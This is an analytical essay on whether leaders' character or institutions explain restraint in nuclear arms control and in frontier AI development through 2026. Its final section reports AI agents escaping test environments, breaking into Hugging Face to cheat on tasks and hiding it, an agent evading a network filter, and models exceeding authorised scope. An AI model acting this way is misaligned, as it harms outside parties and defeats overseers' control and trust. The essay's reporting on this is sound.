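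Inspection also helped win support for the treaty in Washington, where Reagan often repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify." Inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice and keep a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American officials, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile later that decade and eventually deployed it. The United States withdrew in 2019. The reported violation came after inspections ended, which fits the institutional account, but Russia had changed in other ways by then. Perkovich suggests that Moscow may have thought the balance of forces had shifted against it since 1987, which can make a disadvantaged party want to cheat or withdraw. Even so, the limits held for about two decades after both signatories left office.

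### The unverified cuts of 1991

Some of the largest nuclear cuts in history took place without a treaty or inspectors. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its surface ships and attack submarines, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. By comparison, the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they had signed that July.

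Bush wanted the Soviet Union's short-range nuclear weapons back in Russia under guard. Communist hard-liners had briefly overthrown Gorbachev in August, the country was coming apart, and many of its thousands of short-range weapons were in republics that were about to become independent. The American weapons had lost much of their purpose, because nuclear shells with a range of a few dozen kilometres would have landed in a newly united Germany or in countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. Many Democrats in Congress wanted deeper cuts than Bush did, so another president is unlikely to have refused these. The people in charge probably had more influence on the speed of the cuts. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, chose to act first and let Moscow reciprocate rather than open another long negotiation.

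After Gorbachev's fall, Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended the promises in January 1992, and by that summer Russia had moved the short-range weapons in the other republics to its own territory. The United States finished destroying its ground-launched weapons in 2003. Russia says that it cut its short-range arsenal by about three-quarters, but outsiders have never been able to verify this. American officials later concluded that Russia had not kept all its promises. Independent estimates of the remaining arsenal range from about 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

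The lack of verification has caused lasting problems. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and gave it as a reason the United States wanted a different treaty. Both governments have also begun to move away from the 1991 promises without having to notify anyone. Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for American submarines.

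### Iran's religious ruling

For more than twenty years, Iran's government has said that a fatwa, or religious ruling, by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, forbids the country to have nuclear weapons. If that is true, it would be one of the purest cases of moral restraint on record. Iranian diplomats told the International Atomic Energy Agency in August 2005 that the fatwa prohibited producing, stockpiling and using such weapons. The state broadcaster still presents it as proof that faith can guide a nation to peace, as in Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026).

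The first difficulty is the scope of Khamenei's prohibition. His statement quoted in Ynet's *‘Nuclear fatwa is dead’* calls the use of weapons of mass destruction forbidden, but describes their production and stockpiling only as a danger. Iran also enriched uranium to levels with no peaceful application and obstructed inspectors, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine*. Neither action proves that the ruling was insincere, because a government can do both without building a bomb. But they do mean that Iran, at best, held back only from the last steps toward a bomb.

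Self-interest could explain Iran's restraint. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003. That year, American troops invaded neighboring Iraq, and inspectors were examining Iranian plants that had recently come to light. Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons dates from the same period, so nobody can tell from the timing whether Iran stopped out of conscience or fear. According to *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* in Israel National News, Khamenei's adviser Ali Larijani warned in April 2025 that an American or Israeli attack could force Iran to build nuclear weapons despite the ruling, so at least one insider regarded the prohibition as conditional on Iran's security.

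After American and Israeli forces killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, whether restraint outlasts a leader became a practical question. Shia scholars disagree about whether his ruling against nuclear weapons still holds. Nasrawi (2026), in *By killing Khamenei, the US/Israel killed his ban on nukes*, argues that the ruling ended with his death because believers should generally follow a living jurist. According to The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's nuclear fatwa die with him* (2026), many scholars think the ruling does not lapse automatically, but that his successor decides whether it still applies. His son Mojtaba succeeded him and did not mention the ruling in his first message as leader.

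By late November 2026 he had neither reaffirmed nor overturned the ruling. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said the doctrine had not changed, but acknowledged a serious debate and noted that Russia and China opposed a change. Mohammad Jafar Asadi, a senior general, suggested that religious rulings on the subject could change over time, according to Shafaq News' *Iranian general*. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and of Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

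ScheerPost's *The Bomb and the Ayatollah* (2026) makes the most plausible case for the ruling's influence, one that does not depend on Khamenei's sincerity. A government whose legitimacy is partly religious would damage itself by reversing a public prohibition from its highest authority, whatever the prohibition's exact legal status. In that respect the ruling works more like a norm than like one man's conscience. The ruling still stands officially nine months after his death, which fits this view but also fits a simpler explanation, that war has damaged Iran's nuclear plants and rushing to build a bomb could bring another attack. Iran has barred international inspectors from its nuclear sites, so outsiders cannot be sure that it is still showing restraint.

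### The end of New START

Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and was due to expire in February 2021. Donald Trump, who had insisted on including China and on a wider freeze, left office that January without extending it. Joe Biden extended it for five years two weeks after his inauguration, two days before it would have expired. The treaty, the rival and the threat were nearly the same in both months, so the extension is strong evidence that a change of leader can decide the fate of an agreement. However, the two presidents differed about how to bargain with Russia and China, and that difference does not show which of them was more conscientious.

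New START's limits outlasted its inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he said that he could not admit Americans to nuclear sites while their government sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits. Russia seems to have done so, or nearly so. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty's expiry, quotes an official American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. As under the first SALT agreement, satellites can still count launchers, but not the warheads on them.

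New START allowed only one extension, so keeping its limits beyond 5 February 2026 required a new understanding. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. When the treaty expired, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than fifty years. That day Trump wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

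Neither government has announced that it has exceeded the old limits. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within them only as long as the United States did. The United States has made no such promise, and DiNanno pointed out that it could deploy stored warheads if the president ordered it. Each side has reason to wait. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if a race began. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* nevertheless judged that both countries were poised to deploy more. This restraint, which depends on each side watching the other, resembles the promises of 1991, except that both sides were then reducing their arsenals.

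The U.S. and Russian militaries agreed on the day the treaty expired to restore a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Negotiations on a replacement treaty have moved more slowly. Trump's officials want to include China because its arsenal is growing quickly, but China has refused, saying the two larger powers should cut theirs first. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

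On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first joint meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Reagan and Gorbachev had used at Geneva in 1985, two years before their missile treaty. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News noted in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that they set no deadline or format for it and did not commit to a new treaty.

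## Experiments on moral character, training and public support

In the case histories, leaders' characters were hard to separate from the pressures on them. Experimenters can separate the two by randomly assigning similar people to different situations. The character account assumes that people have stable moral dispositions, that these dispositions persist under pressure, and that upbringing or training can form them. Researchers have tested these assumptions on students and soldiers, but never on a head of state deciding about a weapon.

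### Seminary students in a hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied whether students training for the ministry at Princeton Theological Seminary would help a stranger who seemed ill. Each student prepared a short talk and then walked to another building to record it. Some talks were about careers for seminary graduates, and others were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller rescues a wounded man whom two religious officials have passed by. An assistant told some students that they were late, others that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

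Sixteen of the 40 students offered some help, if only by telling someone about the man. Several times, a student on his way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over him. Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who thought they were late. The students had earlier answered questionnaires about their religion, including whether they valued it for its own sake or for what it brought them, but their answers did not predict who would help.

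Many of the students in a hurry realised only afterwards that the man might have needed help, and others arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson did not conclude that the students were callous. They had hurried because someone was waiting for them, so they had to let down either the stranger or the experimenter. A conscientious official with a deadline could face the same conflict.

The percentages come from very few people. One of the ten students who thought they were late helped, compared with five of the eight who had time to spare. If one more of the ten had helped, the difference between the two groups would not have been statistically significant on a standard exact test.

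The evidence about the parable is weaker still. Of the students about to speak on it, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson found this difference could be due to chance and concluded that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that their data did not justify that conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −6 to +54 percentage points, so the parable may have had no effect or a very large one.

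The experiment also tested a snap decision, whereas governments take years to decide about a weapon. Darley and Batson suggested that personality has more influence on decisions people have time to consider. Among the 16 helpers, religious outlook predicted how they helped. Those with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to persist with a plan of their own, such as taking the man for coffee, after he had said he was all right. A sample of 16 provides only weak evidence, but it favours character as an explanation when decisions are slow. Stanford SPARQ, which draws practical advice from such research, recommends reducing time pressure so that people respond more readily to others in need. A law requiring a delay before a weapons test might similarly reduce the time pressure on a leader.

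### Stable traits and single decisions

The philosopher John Doris used this experiment and others in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue for situationism, the view that circumstances explain conduct better than broad character traits do. People with general virtues such as compassion or honesty should behave well across many kinds of situation, but small changes in circumstances often made a large difference to how people behaved. Doris allowed that people may have narrower traits, such as honesty in exams. He advised people to rely less on their own character and to choose their situations more carefully. For weapons, that advice favours institutions, because inspections and divided authority change the situation in which a leader decides.

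Some of the evidence is fragile. In a 1972 study that Doris discussed, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a public telephone helped a woman pick up some papers, compared with one of 25 who had found nothing. Another team failed to reproduce the result. A larger body of evidence comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who was honest in one situation was not especially likely to be honest in another. The average correlation between pairs of tests was about 0.23.

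Defenders of character traits reply that traits predict a person's average behaviour much better than they predict any single act. If every pair of acts correlates at *r*, the average of *n* acts correlates at *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) with the average of *n* others. With *r* = 0.23 and *n* = 10, the result is a strong correlation of 0.75. But the average of ten acts correlates at only about 0.42 with one new act, and even an unlimited record of past conduct could not raise that above 0.48.

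This reply makes a good case that stable dispositions exist, but it does less to explain a single decision to give up a weapon. Someone who knew everything about a leader's past honesty would still often be wrong about what the leader would do next. Character should be a better guide when restraint requires many decisions, such as refusing to fund a programme year after year.

The philosopher Christian Miller accepts that people have stable traits but argues that most are mixed, meaning neither virtues nor vices. Someone with a mixed trait might reliably help others when feeling guilty and hold back when afraid of embarrassment. Gorbachev's government kept the arms promises that foreigners could check and broke one that they could not, a pattern that a mixed trait could produce. If Miller is right, voters would need to know in which situations a candidate behaves well. Some defenders of virtue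 answer that it was always supposed to be rare, so an experiment on 40 seminarians cannot refute it. That is fair, but a society can rely less on having virtuous leaders if virtue is rare.

### Whether training changes conduct

In surveys of American soldiers in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, 13–14% admitted damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily, and about 6% admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant unnecessarily. A commanding general then ordered ethics training for his troops. Leaders first took the course from their own superiors, then taught it to the soldiers they led by showing and discussing clips from films such as *Platoon*. Each session lasted 60–90 minutes.

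*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared anonymous surveys of two random samples from one brigade. The first sample answered about four months before the training began, and the second three to four months after it ended.

| Soldiers' answers | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
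| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these changes except the fall in hitting and kicking are statistically significant. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the soldiers reported their own conduct after their leaders had told them how they were expected to behave. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not track changes in individual soldiers. Warner and colleagues reply that anonymity encouraged honest answers. They add that misconduct elsewhere in Iraq rose with time in the country, so they would have expected it to rise among these soldiers without the training.

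The later months of the deployment may have been quieter, which would reduce misconduct even without training. The share of soldiers who had come under attack or ambush during the deployment was 50% in the study's first survey and 51% in its second, although the second group had been in Iraq about seven months longer.

Combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure raised a soldier's odds of damaging property or hitting someone unnecessarily by about 7%. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the others, which would roughly double their odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict this kind of misconduct once the researchers controlled for combat exposure.

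Even if the training worked, an hour or so of discussion is unlikely to have formed new virtues. Warner and colleagues think the training probably succeeded because leaders' discussions made soldiers more aware of ethical issues and of what their superiors expected, which would be a change in the unit's norms.

Evidence from universities on whether studying ethics changes behavior is mixed. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then examined campus restaurant receipts. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The study observed conduct directly and found that teaching changed it, though only for one specific choice over a short period. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professors of ethics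 behaved no better than other professors on most of their measures. The ethicists were far more likely than professors outside philosophy to call eating meat wrong, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how many had eaten it at their last evening meal.

### Virtue for officers who use AI

Some military writers think AI makes officers' character more important. *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kuennen, 2023) describes a workshop about a case in which target-identification software contributed to civilian deaths. The participants debated whether the analyst, developers, senior leaders or operator was most responsible, until a young officer said it was the commander. Kuennen also focuses on commanders, because the law already holds them liable for war crimes by their subordinates and because AI can spread responsibility among many people. He argues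 that rules built into software cannot make an officer notice a moral problem or care enough to act on it. He therefore recommends open-ended discussion, practice with AI tools in realistic exercises, and regular reminders of the Defense Department's ethical principles.

The Iraq study gives some support for discussion, but the evidence for moral reminders is weaker. In the Good Samaritan experiment, the parable served as a reminder minutes before the test, but the results don't show whether it helped. Kuennen argues for his programme but does not test it.

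*The Future Frontier of Military Leadership*, a 2025 opinion article, goes further and proposes that the armed forces measure officers' integrity and empathy and consider moral courage in promotions. It cites research in which units that thought their leaders were morally grounded reported more cohesion and better performance under stress. But cohesion and trust in a leader do not necessarily make a unit restrained. And if test scores affected promotion, ambitious officers would soon learn how to score well.

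Both proposals concern people who use weapons that others have decided to build. In an essay in Mere Orthodoxy, Phillips raises the same question about AI companies' engineers and managers, asking what habits they would need and which traits companies should prize. But he observes that stockholders want skilled executives and treat personal virtue as irrelevant as long as the executives obey the law.

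### Hawks, doves and the price of a treaty

A leader who wants restraint also has to win support for it at home. Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked 1,200 Americans about a fictional president in 2027 during a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, which avoided a selection effect. Some respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises, and others that he had kept the existing policy. The withdrawal raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. Even when China responded with friendship, respondents penalised the dove, while they rewarded the hawk. Voters were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it. In their 2019 journal article, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks conclude that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation.

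That experiment concerned a troop withdrawal and not a treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, studied treaties with a formal model and historical cases, leaving voters out. In their model, a politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *gm*/(*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of resources the politician's country spends on its military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician values international gains relative to consumption at home. A higher *g* means a more hawkish politician.

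For example, suppose both countries spend 25% and a treaty would cut both to 20%. A president with *g* = 1 gets 1.25 now, 1.30 if both comply, and 1.244 if the rival secretly stays at 25%. She will sign only if she expects the rival to comply, so the Senate can infer from her signature that the treaty is probably safe. A dove with *g* = 0.64 gets 1.07 now, 1.12 if both comply, and 1.084 if the rival cheats. He gains either way, so the Senate can't infer from his signature whether the rival will comply.

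The dove can still get the treaty ratified if a well-informed, hawkish senator endorses it. In return, the dove may have to offer concessions, usually more spending on arms that the treaty does not cover. Other senators can trust the endorsement even if they know about the concessions, because the hawkish senator would demand larger ones to endorse an unsafe treaty.

American history fits this fairly well. The Senate approved Nixon's first SALT agreement by 88 votes to 2, and nobody voted against George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia. Jimmy Carter offered higher defence spending to win support for the second SALT treaty, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, and the concessions needed to win support became too great. Barack Obama won ratification of New START by 71 votes to 26 after agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. A president who sincerely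 wants fewer weapons may therefore have to fund new ones, so a treaty can produce less restraint than its limits suggest.

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) argues that hawks have this advantage only where voters can remove their leaders. An autocratic dove has more freedom to pursue peace, and foreign governments may prefer to deal with him because he is keener to cooperate. Goldfien's main examples are Gorbachev, who dealt with Reagan, and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who dealt with the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin. In both cases an autocratic dove made peace with a democratic hawk, so these cases don't show how other pairings would have fared.

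### How readily Americans approve of nuclear use

Public opinion might restrain even a leader without scruples if most people found nuclear weapons abhorrent. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the strength of this aversion in 2013 with a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria. When nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to destroy the site, about 19% of Americans preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Many respondents' aversion therefore depended on the nuclear strike having no military advantage, as the interest account would predict.

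In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked respondents to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% if it would kill two million.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery later repeated a version of this experiment with conventional bombing. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, but that their answers depended heavily on how the questions were asked and whether the survey raised law and ethics. Many people therefore seem to hold the norm but do not always apply it without a reminder, which lawyers and treaties can provide.

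### Students, soldiers and voters as substitutes for leaders

Heads of state differ from all these groups in that they have advisers and secret information, and have won a long contest for power, which may favour people who are ambitious or tolerant of risk. The seminary students had little at stake, and the soldiers in Iraq could not choose which war to fight or which weapons their government would build.

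The experiments are more useful for showing how people respond to a change than for predicting how a leader will act. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups usually responded to the same change in similar ways. A leader may therefore also be less attentive when hurried, or more willing to use a weapon that works better. But this does not mean a president would approve a nuclear strike as often as survey respondents do, since the president would have to give the order and live with the result.

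Voters' survey answers can matter even if voters differ from leaders. A president who expects disapproval to rise by 35 points after a conciliatory gesture has a reason to avoid it, whatever he believes is right. Surveys are therefore more useful for estimating how much public support a leader would lose through restraint than for judging whether the leader would accept that loss.

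## The record of frontier AI developers

OpenAI's founders argued early on about whether a trustworthy person or a binding structure should control advanced AI. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company later made many of their emails public. In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that required when it was unclear.

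By 2017 OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it and to have initial control, which he expected to fade as the board grew. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected that he might still have control when the company came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that it was a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board in February 2018.

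Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control AGI. They answered that his wishes might change once he had the chance to control it. They could make this argument without showing that he was untrustworthy. Jervis similarly warned that decision makers cannot bind their future selves.

### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control and was required to put the mission of making AGI benefit humanity ahead of investors' interests. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company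 at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the directors who had removed him left the board.

A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dispute did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so the episode is not an example of a board trying to restrain AI. It does show that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if staff and funding can leave with him. It also shows how hard character is to judge. Directors and employees who had worked with Altman disagreed about whether to trust him, and Sutskever voted to remove him but within days signed the employees' letter demanding his return.

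Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, tried a different structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect a majority. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust has not faced a public conflict like OpenAI's, so nobody knows whether the directors it elects could stop a profitable product that employees and shareholders wanted.

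### Written promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. No one was assigned to check that OpenAI kept the promise, and there was no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and former staff told reporters that year that the team had never received that much computing power.

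In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues checked promises more systematically by scoring 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, using what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. (Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) A company may guard its weights well and say little about how, so the low score partly reflects secrecy. High scores can also mislead, because a good record of compliance may mean only that the promises were easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

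From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were in place. OpenAI and Google later published broadly similar frameworks. Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, described such if-then commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* as early attempts that companies should try out and keep revising. He thought critics should focus less on the commitments' lack of rigour than on whether companies revised them often and resolved the open questions.

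On 24 February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped the promise. Theaimonitor's *The Voluntary Brake* reports that the new version replaced it with safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and commitments that depend more on what rivals do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

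Anthropic's argument may be correct, but it applied just as well in 2023, when the company made the promise. By 2026, however, its models were approaching the levels at which the promise might bind, which is exactly when an institutional commitment is supposed to hold. This one did not, because the company that had made the rule could also rewrite it. Anthropic's restraint did not end that month. According to Amodei's later account, the company held its Mythos models back from general release from February to June because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it probably lost much of a several-month lead.

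### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic revised its policy, the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 27 February to let the armed forces use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work under an agreement worth up to $200 million. It insisted on two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" drop these exceptions.

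About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* notes that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks.

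Anthropic sued the government in March. The government argued that a supplier able to restrict or alter its model during operations was a security risk. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably punishment for Anthropic's public criticism of the government, which would violate the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

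This refusal is the best evidence of conscience in the companies' record, although it concerns the use of a model and not its development. Anthropic knew the consequences in advance, and no accident had forced it to act. Its terms of use already contained the limits, so it was following an existing rule, but it could have amended those terms, as it had amended its safety policy that same week. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that when he refused.

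Anthropic's rival OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. OpenAI said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and technical controls to enforce the limits. After protests, it tightened the wording on surveillance within days. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI, but it may therefore have improved the terms.

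### What developers held back in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin says in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. Two months later, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow its improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day.

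The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic held back. The source for Google's later releases is the partisan website Freedom Bunker (2026). The two main stages of training are pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back | Trigger | Cost | What rivals did |
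|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability | Delays to research, and about 20% more computing for the activity it monitors | Anthropic paused some of its riskier training. |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent escaped from a restricted training environment | A "real competitive cost", which OpenAI did not quantify | Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 days earlier. |
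| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A missed product launch | Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two models on 9 November. |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No specific incident, but a wish for better security and alignment | Six weeks, when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. |
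| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later models, for 14 days | Fear that AI will soon build its own successors | Two weeks per model, with safety work exempt | OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability. |

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI division, DeepMind, had endorsed Amodei's call, yet Google made four releases in about five weeks. This suggests that agreeing in public committed a company to very little. Google may still have shown restraint by holding back other models without saying so, and Anthropic had not stopped releasing models either.

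### What explains each decision

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August pause to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. The evidence about Astra made an existing rule relevant, because OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Altman also appealed to an earlier promise, saying in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Liability gave OpenAI another reason to pause, since its agents had already broken into one company and a second attack would have been hard to defend in court.

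The measures were substantial. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. However, OpenAI itself chose the length of the pause, and its framework did not require two weeks.

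The September pause followed an incident even more directly. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a filter on internet addresses and consulted an outside chatbot. With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, Reuters reported that internal tests exposed the problem before the planned release. A testing rule can work this way without anyone being especially virtuous. Once the results were on file, releasing the model anyway would also have left the company far more exposed to lawsuits.

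Slowing down may have conflicted less with OpenAI's interests than it appeared to. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by training fewer models, since it can use some of the computers to serve customers. But the shortage came from demand for Astra, so it cannot explain the August pause, which came before Astra's release.

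Anthropic's six-week delay is the hardest to attribute to an incident. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that no specific incident prompted it and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic's safety policy no longer contained a clear rule that would have required the delay. But its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, so its leaders had reason to worry even without OpenAI's accidents. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets.

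Anthropic first disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, more than a month before Amodei's essay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, criticizes the company for presenting the delay to investors as a business risk and to the public as leadership on safety. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. But it accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore made the delay more believable than Amodei's word alone could have.

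Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. This only slightly weakens the case that the delay was a sacrifice, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day. AI shares had fallen after the September essay, so Amodei could not be sure how investors would react.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information,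 but it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks.

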